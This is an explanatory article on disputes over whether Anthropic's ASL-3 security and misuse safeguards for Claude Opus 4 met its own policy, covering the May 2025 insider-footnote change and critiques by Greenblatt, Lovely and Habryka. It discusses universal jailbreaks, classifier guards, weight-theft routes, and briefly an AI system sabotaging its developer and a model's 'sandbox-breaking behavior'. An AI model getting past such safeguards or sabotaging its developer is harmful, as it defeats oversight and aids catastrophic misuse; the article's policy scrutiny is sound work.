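# Outside challenges to AI developers' claims that their security and misuse safeguards were sufficient

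## What does a developer claim when it says its safeguards meet the standard?

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, called frontier models. Several of them have published policies that promise stronger protection for a model once it could help someone cause a catastrophe. Since May 2025 they have released models that, by their own account, need or may need such protection, and they have declared that the protection they built is good enough. Researchers, watchdog groups, commentators and, once, the US government have publicly disputed such declarations. Much of the argument concerns what Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declared when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

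When a developer says its safeguards meet the standard, it is claiming only that, in its own judgment, they pass a test it wrote. That test excludes some attackers.

### Theft and misuse

A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Ordinary customers never hold the weights. They send questions to servers that the developer or a partner controls, where the developer can screen questions and answers and watch for abuse. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer can do none of this. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report accompanying Claude Opus 4, says weights need guarding because a thief would gain the lasting, unsupervised access that a long harmful project needs.

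An attacker can misuse a model without stealing its weights, by using it as any customer would and finding a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A single success may not matter much. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists, some of them from the consultancy Deloitte and the organisation SecureBio, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and concluded that a model would mostly help an attacker by assisting with slow processes over many exchanges. Its safeguards therefore aim to stop universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse on question after question, rather than to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. In a companion report on its misuse safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it was most concerned about universal jailbreaks that extract detailed and accurate answers to most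 questions in a domain.

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) has a Security Standard, which concerns theft of the model's weights, and a Deployment Standard, which concerns misuse. Every earlier Claude model had run under the baseline, ASL-2. In its announcement, Anthropic summarized ASL-2 as training the model to refuse dangerous weapons requests and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves.

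### A finding about the model, and a finding about its protection

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when Claude Opus 4 came out. Anthropic published the first version of this policy (RSP) in September 2023 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

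The most important threshold for ASL-3 is CBRN-3. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. This help is measured against what such people could achieve with the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge at the start. Anthropic acknowledges in footnotes that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it is unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list of the abilities that concern it and treats the list as sensitive. Another threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, triggers the ASL-3 Security Standard but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

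Anthropic's policy requires it to make two formal findings, called determinations. One is about the model's abilities. Anthropic may keep a model at ASL-2 only if it can show that the model is far enough below the threshold; otherwise it must act as though the model had crossed it. To show this, Anthropic must map the likely threats, run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the relevant skills, demonstrate that determined researchers cannot draw those skills out, and forecast informally how far further training might change the result. It tests versions of the model without the usual safety training, because a refusal would hide an ability that someone could use by jailbreaking or stealing the model.

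The other determination is whether the safeguards meet the standard. Anthropic writes a Safeguards Report, which must argue affirmatively that they do. A critic can accept one determination and dispute the other. For example, a critic might agree that a model needs ASL-3 but doubt that the company has reached it, or think the safeguards respectable but object that the company applied them to too few models.

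### Why Anthropic called the activation precautionary

Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, though it did not find that it had. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below that threshold to stay under the ASL-2 standard, although it showed some improvement on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Opus 4 did clearly better. It scored higher on tasks about acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, the other new model Anthropic assessed, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold.

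Test results take longer to interpret as a model approaches the ASL-3 threshold, and Anthropic was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections when it released the model. Anthropic said it didn't wait for an answer because it wanted to be ready to apply the protections before it had to, and because it expected the first version to need debugging and wanted to start early.

"Precautionary" thus describes Anthropic's uncertainty about whether the safeguards were needed, and does not lower the test they have to meet. Anthropic's announcement presents the higher standard in two ways that are in some tension. It is a requirement whenever the company has not yet determined that a model is far enough below a threshold, but also a proactive choice to err on the side of caution. If it was a choice, Anthropic was doing more than it had to, and a flaw in the safeguards may look forgivable.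 The text of version 2.2 favours reading it as a requirement, under which a company that cannot show that a model is far enough below the threshold applies ASL-3.

The uncertainty affects how much a flaw would have mattered. If Opus 4 was well below CBRN-3, a thief with a copy would have posed less danger than the standard was designed for. Anthropic also reserved the right to drop the protections if later tests showed the model didn't need them.

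### The wording of the two tests

Anthropic's standard for theft is whether its measures make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Its standard for misuse is whether they make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Neither standard contains a number. Anthropic chose this approach when it revised the policy in October 2024, replacing detailed technical requirements with outcomes so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more.

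Lists of criteria give the sentences some body. To pass the Deployment Standard, Anthropic must:

- map the threats
- build several layers of defence
- test them by red-teaming
- repair breaches quickly
- monitor the system against evidence specified in advance
- set rules for trusted users who get looser safeguards
- document how the criteria hold on partners' systems

The red-teaming criterion comes closest to a measurable result. It requires that attackers with realistic access and resources be "highly unlikely" to consistently get information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe compared with other available tools. But a footnote leaves open the hours of testing, the level of access and the pass mark. The Security Standard has four criteria: a threat model, alignment with recognised security frameworks, plans for audits, and the same documentation for partners'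 systems.

Two careful assessors could look at the same test results and disagree over whether success was "highly unlikely", and the policy has no rule for settling the disagreement. This weakness makes it harder for people outside the company to hold it to the standard. A fixed pass mark would also have a drawback, because attacks change faster than policies do.

The phrase "most attackers" is easier to pin down, because the policy names them.

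| Kind of attacker | In scope for the ASL-3 Security Standard | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Groups outside government | Hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attack chains on zero-day flaws (flaws the software's maker does not yet know of) |
| States | Programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example through new attack chains or a compromised insider |
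| Insiders | Employees without access to systems that process model weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it; insiders whom a state has compromised |

The wording in the insider row dates from 14 May 2025, the same month as the release. The executive summary of version 2.2 summarizes the whole test as protection against "non-state attackers", which is slightly inaccurate because the standard covers some state activity and excludes the strongest private groups.

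Anthropic's reason for excluding these states and elite groups is that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. An intelligence service with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps undergraduates. This argument is sound for thieves who use the weights themselves, but it does not address those who sell, leak or lose them to someone else, which would make the model available to the people CBRN-3 is about.

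### What Anthropic showed for its security

Anthropic's activation report begins with six things an attacker might do: compromise an employee's laptop or phone, tamper with software that Anthropic depends on, break into an office, attack servers in the cloud, expand a limited permission into a greater one, or carry the data out once inside. The company had put in place more than 100 new controls against these attacks, and it described a few of them in detail.

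One safeguard is two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. These requirements make it less likely that an attacker could reach the weights with one employee's stolen credentials. Other controls block unapproved programs on company devices and require extra review and cryptographic signatures for changes to sensitive code.

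Anthropic described these as mostly the established practice of security-conscious organisations, except for its limits on outgoing data, which it called egress bandwidth controls. These limits make theft slow because model weights are so large. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, a thief could copy one terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. If outgoing traffic is limited to ten megabits per second, the same theft takes more than nine days, during which someone may notice. (These are round figures for illustration; Anthropic gave neither the size of its weights nor its limits.) The approach is attractive because it can still work after the other defences have failed. But in May 2025 Anthropic called its version "preliminary" and wrote that it expected to reach, over time, the point where theft before detection would be very difficult.

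Anthropic's policy history page (Anthropic, 2026) includes a non-binding list of security plans from October 2024. The list includes two-party approval, approved-software lists and decoys such as fake model weights, but not limits on outgoing data. Comparing it with the measures Anthropic later reported suggests that the company did much of what it had planned and added the data limits, but doesn't show how thoroughly it carried out each measure. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the steps still under way, but did not say how many there were or which controls they affected.

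Staffing is one of the few areas where an outsider can compare a reported figure with the developer's stated expectation. In its policy, Anthropic expected the standard to require roughly 5 to 10% of employees to work in security and related areas. Its activation report gives 5.2%, just inside that range, and Anthropic counted the commitment as fulfilled. The figure includes "security-adjacent" roles, which the report does not define, and headcount is better evidence of effort than of strong security.

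Audits would be better evidence, but the standard only requires Anthropic to develop plans to audit its security programme and share the findings with management. The company can declare the standard met before the audits are finished, and it need not publish them. It expected the work to include independent checks of its threat model, sampling of whether controls operate as intended, and attacks by recognised experts. Anthropic wrote in the report that third parties had audited the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and made important suggestions for improvement, but it did not name the auditors, print the suggestions or report how many it had adopted. It also listed certificates such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which require audits but cover the management of information security in general, not whether a company is "highly protected" in the sense of ASL-3.

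The public evidence gives some confidence that Anthropic had built a substantial security programme, broadly of the kind its policy described. The stronger conclusion, that the programme would defeat most of the attackers in scope, rests on tests and audits that Anthropic kept private. Some of that secrecy is hard to avoid, since a published list of weaknesses would mainly help thieves.

The misuse half of the report has the same structure. The main safeguard is a set of classifier guards, separate models that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful content. Anthropic supplements them with slower monitoring after the event, rewards for people who report universal jailbreaks, a watch on forums and black markets, and rapid retraining after a breach. At launch the guards covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also names chemical, radiological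 and nuclear ones. Anthropic stated outright that it believed its measures met the deployment test. Its chapter on security ends less directly, with a table that matches measures to criteria and the list of improvements still to come. In the report's conclusion, Anthropic added that it was not declaring "total assurance" against the threats it had considered.

### Who decides

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make both determinations. The officer is a staff member whose job is to reduce catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure the policy works. The two receive the reports, judge whether the case is good enough and decide any question of deployment. Before going ahead, they share the decision and the reports with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.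 The policy gives neither body a vote on the determination.

Anthropic generally uses feedback from internal and external experts to improve later assessments. On high-stakes issues, the two officers will "likely" ask for it before they decide. Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the same two officers' judgement and aims to clarify the wording in the next update. Because terms like "highly protected" and "robust" are so open, this rule gives the people who apply the test considerable say over what it means.

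They also face the consequences if the safeguards fall short, because Anthropic must then restrict deployment and further training. It may use stopgaps that give the same assurance, but if none do, it must withdraw the model, or delete the weights if they are not secure. This does not imply bad faith, but it does mean that a declaration under the policy is about as credible as the evidence published with it.

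### The same kind of claim elsewhere, and in 2026

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI, a model at High could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a model at Critical could create unprecedented new ones. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at Critical it applies the same condition to development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A critic on LessWrong objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that "sufficiently" minimising a risk would be the right standard for any level of danger, so the wording is almost uninformative. This objection applies slightly less to Anthropic's wording. According to Anthropic,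 Google DeepMind also adopted a broadly similar framework. Since January 2026, the California law SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so such policies are no longer purely voluntary there.

Anthropic's terms have changed since it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on tests and safeguards released with those models on 1 September, uses the levels CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological risk. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon, which is close to the old CBRN-3. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model at CB-1 but not CB-2 and said it had the "same expanded biological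 safeguards" as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The paragraph with this finding does not mention ASL-3. Anthropic still uses the older term in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) called "Notes on ASLs", and in a risk report section on ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection levels.

Developers now also make claims that compare a new model's safeguards with an earlier model's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, presents one model in two forms, Fable with strong safeguards for everyone and Mythos for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer blocks on biology requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and said that the safeguards were as robust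 as before. Both can be true if the blocks that disappeared were false alarms, but a count of blocks cannot show whether they were. The claim that the safeguards are as robust as before also depends on the evidence that Fable 5.1's safeguards were robust.

The finding about the model's abilities is also a matter of judgement. The commentator thezvi agreed with Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the new model did not reach CB-2. He added that Anthropic should say what result would have changed its mind.

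## Did Anthropic lower its security bar before saying it met it?

Judging by the text of its policy, Anthropic did lower its bar. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard by rewriting a footnote about insiders. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that the model would run under ASL-3. The next day Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, publicly objected that a company should not quietly lower a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. He also suspected that Anthropic had been out of compliance with its own policy until it changed the footnote. He inferred this from the timing, and nothing Anthropic published around the release confirms or refutes it.

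### The old footnote and the new one

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 31 March 2025, and version 2.2 (2025) replaced it a little over six weeks later. The new version kept the overall test for security but changed the protection required against Anthropic's own staff.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the controls | "mitigate most insider risk" | "mitigate basic insider risk" |
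| Out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Definitions | None in the footnote | A basic insider has no access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has lasting access or can request temporary access. |
| Promise of more | Stronger protection as part of preparing for ASL-4 | Stronger protection as part of preparing for higher security levels |

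Under the old wording, an engineer who worked with the weights and decided to copy them for money, or out of a grudge, was an attacker Anthropic had to plan for. The only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. The new wording excludes the engineer, and it also excludes anyone a state has recruited or coerced, however clumsy. (Whether "insider" takes in the staff of the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models is a separate dispute.)

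The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition depends on access, not skill. A new engineer who has never hacked anything is a sophisticated insider if her job lets her request access to the relevant systems, while a gifted hacker in the sales department who can't request it is a basic insider. Anthropic's activation report listed sophisticated insiders as out of scope and referred readers to version 2.2 for the distinction, so anyone who didn't look it up would probably think the term meant spies.

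The old bar was less clear than Greenblatt's criticism suggests, though the more natural reading of the old footnote is that the exception was narrow and all other insiders counted. Anthropic itself described the new text as excluding people, not as clarifying who was already excluded. But the old bar covered only "most insider risk", so Anthropic could have argued that it was allowed to leave out the few people with access to the weights. There is a hint of this in the changelog, where Anthropic wrote that only one kind of insider had previously been "explicitly" excluded.

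Anthropic disclosed the change publicly. It recorded the change on its policy page under the date it took effect, with a marked-up comparison of the two texts, and gave reasons in the changelog. Greenblatt thanked the company for keeping such a page. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" there, and its 22 May announcement said it would continue to improve defences against "more sophisticated insider threats", among other things. But a reader would have had to compare footnotes to learn that the standard had covered more people eight days earlier.

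Anthropic had also narrowed the standard before. In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, it wanted ASL-3 security to make theft unlikely by attackers outside government and significantly expensive even for states. By version 2.1, the standard no longer covered states that specifically target the company.

### How many people fall outside the standard

Greenblatt's first complaint was that outsiders cannot tell how large the excluded group is, because Anthropic did not explain what counts as a system that processes model weights. He guessed that it would include any way of working with the weights other than through a restricted interface that the company had very good reason to trust. If so, the exclusion could cover a large fraction of the technical staff.

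Anthropic's changelog refers to the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" but doesn't give a figure. How much the exclusion matters depends on that number. In a hypothetical company of 1,000, the exclusion would be a modest gap if 30 people could request access, but if 400 could, it would cover most of the people who would know how to carry out a theft. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that do not touch the weights directly and to replace lasting access with temporary grants. The tools would shrink the group, but temporary grants would not, because anyone who can request access already counts as a sophisticated insider under the new definition.

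Organised cybercrime groups remain in scope, but Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could be "highly protected" against them if a large share of its technical staff falls outside the standard. His reason was that criminals often get in by hacking an employee and using that employee's access.

Under its written standard, Anthropic must stop a criminal gang even if the gang has taken over an engineer's account, but it need not show that it can stop the engineer acting for herself. The defences also differ somewhat. A physical security key blocks a thief who has only the engineer's password, but it doesn't block the engineer, who has the key. A colleague who must approve each request may notice one she never mentioned, but is less likely to refuse one she explains in person. The difference mostly disappears once malware is running on a laptop where she has already unlocked her access, because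 the criminal is then roughly in her position. Anthropic put compromised employee devices first in its own list of attack routes. So Greenblatt's argument has force, though it doesn't prove that a company that fails against insiders must also fail against criminals.

The two-party control described in the previous section, under which a second person must approve access to the weights, applies to the same people the new footnote excludes. Anthropic had therefore built at least one defence against them. On 14 May it gave up the obligation to show that such defences were good enough, but the weights may have been as well protected after the change as before.

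Greenblatt also thought the change would weaken an informal check by Anthropic's own employees. An employee who understands security can most easily judge the company's defenses by asking how she would steal the weights herself. Under version 2.1, an engineer who found an easy way had grounds to report a possible breach of the policy, and Anthropic has an anonymous channel for such reports. Under version 2.2, the same discovery might not indicate a breach.

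### Why Anthropic thought insiders mattered less

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the dangers ASL-3 addresses do not depend much on insider theft. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak a likelier route to that than stolen weights, so it did not think a few employees capable of theft would change the risk much. For AI research, the relevant threshold is AI R&D-4, which covers replacing an entry-level researcher. There the company worried mainly about an AI system sabotaging its developer from within, which requires no theft.

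Greenblatt was somewhat sympathetic to the argument about weapons, but objected that people may steal a model simply because it is valuable, and that it could then spread widely. Methods for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model also improve, so a stolen copy may become more useful to an attacker over time. Anthropic may well be right about which route is more likely, but its comparison leaves out how long the harm lasts, since a developer can repair a jailbreak but cannot recall a copy of the weights.

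Greenblatt disagreed more strongly about AI research. A model that can replace junior researchers is fast and cheap, and at some tasks better than any human. He guessed that it might make AI research about 1.5 times as fast, and he read the scenario *AI 2027* as implying about twice as fast. A hostile or careless group that stole such a model would get the same speedup.

Anthropic's position on this point is also hard to reconcile with its own policy. At the AI R&D-4 threshold, the policy requires a written case that Anthropic has addressed the risks from misaligned models, and it requires the ASL-3 Security Standard, which exists to prevent theft. It is unclear why Anthropic chose that standard if the danger at that threshold generally has nothing to do with theft. If theft does matter there, it seems odd to leave out the people best placed to commit it.

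Anthropic's thresholds for AI research ability also do not require ASL-4 security until a model reaches AI R&D-5. Until then, a standard that does not require protection against employees with access would be enough. A model reaches AI R&D-5 if it causes two years of growth in effective compute in one year. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic roughly estimates that it grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024: 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after training. Two years of such growth is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. Greenblatt estimated that this might correspond to AI research running about five times as fast as it otherwise would, and that the company might notice late. He thought that AI R&D-4 should probably trigger ASL-4 security instead.

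This part of his criticism is more about the policy than about Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic put under ASL-3 because of biological weapons. But it nearly mattered in practice with Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy replaced version 2.2, Anthropic found that the model did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder.

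### Had Anthropic already missed the old bar?

Anthropic's duty to protect a model's weights begins as soon as it cannot clear that model, even if nobody outside the company can use the model. Any stopgap, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, must give the same assurance as the protection it stands in for.

Greenblatt reasoned from this rule that Anthropic needed ASL-3 security as soon as it had a model it could not clear. He asked why Anthropic would change the wording days before release if its security already satisfied version 2.1. He suggested that the security it had ready might satisfy only the new wording, in which case Anthropic had been out of compliance between the finding about the model and 14 May.

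Greenblatt listed several possible innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard for a while with measures too burdensome to keep up, or kept the weights only in secure storage until the new standard took effect, deleting all other copies. A late security assessment might have exposed a gap, which the company then covered with temporary measures. Or Anthropic might have made its finding about the model only after 14 May. Greenblatt hoped this last explanation was wrong, because it would mean the company had decided only about a week before release. He wrote that it would be especially bad if Anthropic had delayed its tests until the standard was lowered.

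Anthropic may also have been able to meet the old requirement but decided it wasn't worth the expense, which would fit the reasons in the changelog. Protecting weights from a company's own researchers is expensive. A commenter on Greenblatt's post described having a second, randomly chosen person inspect all the code and commands whenever someone works with the weights in a non-basic way, in offices and data centres cut off from the internet. A company has little reason to argue over such a rule until it is about to apply. That would explain the timing of the change without any breach, but it would also mean that Anthropic changed the rule because it was about to apply.

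Anthropic's published account of its preparations does little to settle the question. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary by then. So it had been working towards the standard for some time and was not surprised by a test result in May. But the obligation begins with a formal finding, not a decision to prepare, and Anthropic's report gives no date for that finding.

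Anthropic's record of admitting lapses counts slightly in its favour. In October 2024 it disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of its policy, including completing a set of tests three days late. Its public log, which has entries up to August 2026, contains no admission about insiders. A company that reports a three-day delay is perhaps less likely to conceal a serious breach, but Anthropic itself decides what counts as a serious breach.

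The change and the release were probably related, and it is reasonable to infer that Anthropic did not want to be held to the old wording once ASL-3 was in force. Showing an actual breach would require knowing the date of the finding and the state of the controls on that date. An outside auditor could establish both quickly, and Greenblatt's main conclusion was that nobody should trust policies like this one without more auditing and public visibility.

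He did not think a temporary period of weaker security for Claude Opus 4, if there was one, was "that big of a deal". He guessed that the models of the time, with no safeguards at all, would cause around 50,000 expected deaths a year. This is an average that includes unlikely disasters, so a one in 200 chance each year of a pandemic that kills ten million people would give the same figure. He called the figure low only in comparison with risks to human survival, and he did not show how he reached it. He also thought that other companies had worse security commitments, and that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to need ASL-3 but had much weaker protection. He worried that outsiders would still have to take Anthropic's word for its security when the models were far more dangerous.

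### The promise to define ASL-4

On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely made a different charge about the same policy in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). He reported that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but had released a model under ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic contacted him again to point out that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely added this reply and clarified that a marked-up document linked from the version history page discussed the removal of the promise, although the main version history did not flag it.

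Both sides have a point, because the meaning of "ASL-4" had changed. In 2023 people used the term for both a kind of model and a set of safeguards, but since October 2024 it has referred only to safeguards. Version 2.2 contains a threshold called CBRN-4, which a model reaches if it can substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. More concretely, Anthropic described a model that would let a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. It expected such a model to need ASL-4 safeguards, but left the description of those safeguards to a future update. The two replies Lovely received are also hard to reconcile, because if a level is now a set of safeguards, as the spokesperson explained, then a list of thresholds does not define it.

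An Anthropic employee replied online that Lovely's statement was false and cited CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 as the ASL-4 thresholds. The employee was right about CBRN-4, but AI R&D-4, despite its number, requires ASL-3 security. The research threshold that requires ASL-4 security is AI R&D-5.

Anthropic's original promise was more specific than either side's summary of it. Anthropic worded it in three ways in 2023. The loosest was to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Elsewhere in the document, it committed to define ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and in a table it listed both capabilities and "warning sign evaluations" to be defined before that training. Anthropic did not clearly promise a description of ASL-4 safeguards in any of the three, which weakens Lovely's complaint. In the two stricter wordings, it did promise to define tests before training, well ahead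 of release. Lovely noted that the 2025 policy has thresholds but no detailed warning-sign tests. Anthropic did test Opus 4 and rule out a need for ASL-4, so some kind of tests existed by the release, but that does not establish that Anthropic had defined them before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Lovely reposted *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, asked whether the precautionary label meant that Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it had never found that Opus 4 reached the threshold. This defence is weak because Anthropic had to treat Opus 4 as though it had crossed the threshold, and the 2023 promise applied as soon as ASL-3 evaluations were triggered, even without a final finding.

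Anthropic has a better defense, which is that it had already withdrawn the promise in version 2.1 of its policy, on 31 March 2025, 52 days before the May release. Anthropic explained in the changelog that dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels, and that it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The shorter entry on its policy page mentions the new commitment but not the one it replaced. Lovely was right that a visitor to that page would not have noticed the withdrawal, and the spokesperson pointed him to the wrong revision by citing October 2024.

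### Breaking a commitment and revising it

A company breaks a commitment if it acts against the text still in force, and revises it if it first changes the text by its own procedure. On the public evidence, Anthropic revised its promise about ASL-4. It also revised the insider rule, but may have broken that rule before doing so.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and the 2023 version provided for "course corrections to existing levels and safety measures". Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The spokesperson cited this procedure when Lovely asked what a commitment is worth if the company can withdraw it. Lovely was not reassured, partly because the Trust was due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, according to earlier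 reporting in *TIME*, and Anthropic's website listed only four directors. This is weak evidence that the procedure failed in this case, but a more basic problem is that everyone involved in it belongs to the company or to a body the company set up.

Version 2.2 also lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent protection, but Anthropic must then acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in pressing the US government to regulate. Neither duty applied to the insider change, because Anthropic did not rely on this clause. It argued instead that the excluded protection was unnecessary.

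A company that learns its threat model was mistaken should correct it. Lovely accepted that rules sometimes need to change, but asked for a clear line between clarifying a detail and going back on a promise. The insider change was more than a clarification. In the comments on his repost, Lovely called it "a more significant walkback" than the one he had reported. That seems fair, because the ASL-4 promise concerned preparation for later models, while the insider rule was part of the standard that Anthropic was about to declare it had met.

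The same issue returned when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concluded that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice. It also raised the concern that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In May 2025, Anthropic was only partly honest about its constraints. It explained why it thought protection against sophisticated insiders was unnecessary, but did not say whether it had that protection when it dropped the requirement.

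## Does Anthropic's security claim cover the companies that host its models?

Anthropic's security claim does cover the companies that host its models, on the most natural reading of the policy in force in 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude from their own data centres. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and it did not expressly exempt teams at these companies. When a critic argued that Anthropic was probably failing to meet this requirement, two Anthropic employees replied that the May 2025 change to the insider rule had put his scenario out of scope. One of them later explained his reading in a way that brought most of the hosts' staff back into scope. He believed that Anthropic was protected against them, but no public evidence shows whether it was. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the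 disputed wording.

### Habryka's argument

The critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. In November 2025 Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the security of a company's weights is at most as good as the security of whoever hosts them. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same text one or two months earlier. His argument runs as follows:

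1. Anthropic has committed to being highly protected against corporate espionage teams, including those at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. These three companies hold copies of Claude's weights in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. A host has physical access to its own machines, so an espionage team with a senior executive's backing could reach the ones that run Claude.
4. A competent team with that access could copy the weights without much difficulty.
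5. Anthropic is therefore probably not meeting its commitment.

Anthropic listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers in scope, but whether that includes teams at the companies that host its models is open to interpretation. The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, even if the partner used different safeguards. This suggests that Anthropic did not mean to relax the standard when it gave a partner its model weights.

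Habryka considered whether hosts might fall under the exception for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing and the ability to devise new attacks. He thought a host would need neither a state's backing nor a new kind of attack to get at machines it already owns, and that a list long enough to include Amazon and Google could hardly stop at ten. His point about numbers is fair, but his point about methods is weaker because the exception depends on a group's capabilities, not on how it carries out a particular theft. A company the size of Google arguably has the resources of a state. Anthropic's reason for the exception was that the model would add little to such a group's ability to do harm, and that reasoning also applies to a company that trains its own frontier models. Anthropic's employees did not use this defence when they replied.

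Habryka inferred the weights' locations from the many regions where Amazon and Google offered Claude, and from a partnership with Microsoft that Anthropic announced on the day he published. This is a safe inference, since a model cannot run without its weights and his argument holds if even one site is vulnerable. He was guessing that the sites were ordinary data centres with no special precautions for Claude. He thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras there, or entry records that the host could not alter, but he cited no evidence from inside the data centres.

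Access could allow theft because whoever owns a machine can usually get at what is on it, and a machine that runs a model has to hold the weights in some usable form. Anthropic has published a report on "confidential inference", which covers ways of running a model that make the weights much harder to get at. Habryka guessed from its framing and timing that the data centres Anthropic used did not yet follow all of the report's recommendations, though a company may also recommend what it already does. He said he was reasonably familiar with computer security and had thought about the question for a few dozen hours, but was not that confident.

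Some of the controls Anthropic described in May 2025 also look less useful against a host. Limits on outgoing data slow a thief who must send the weights out through a network Anthropic controls, but they presumably do less against the company that owns the network. The rule that a second person must approve access to the weights only works on people who need that approval, and a host may not need it.

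In a postscript, Habryka made a further claim with less confidence. He suspected that outside attackers far less capable than a state could now steal the weights, because he understood Microsoft's data centres to have a much worse reputation for security than Google's or Amazon's. This would be a more serious failure than the one in his main argument, because Anthropic could not excuse it under any definition of "insider". He offered no evidence beyond the reputation. He published because the policy researcher Miles Brundage had expressed concern.

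### What Anthropic's employees replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all the environments where it deploys models, and that "cloud environments are no different". Clinton said Anthropic had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named, and agreed that it would have been in violation if it had. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

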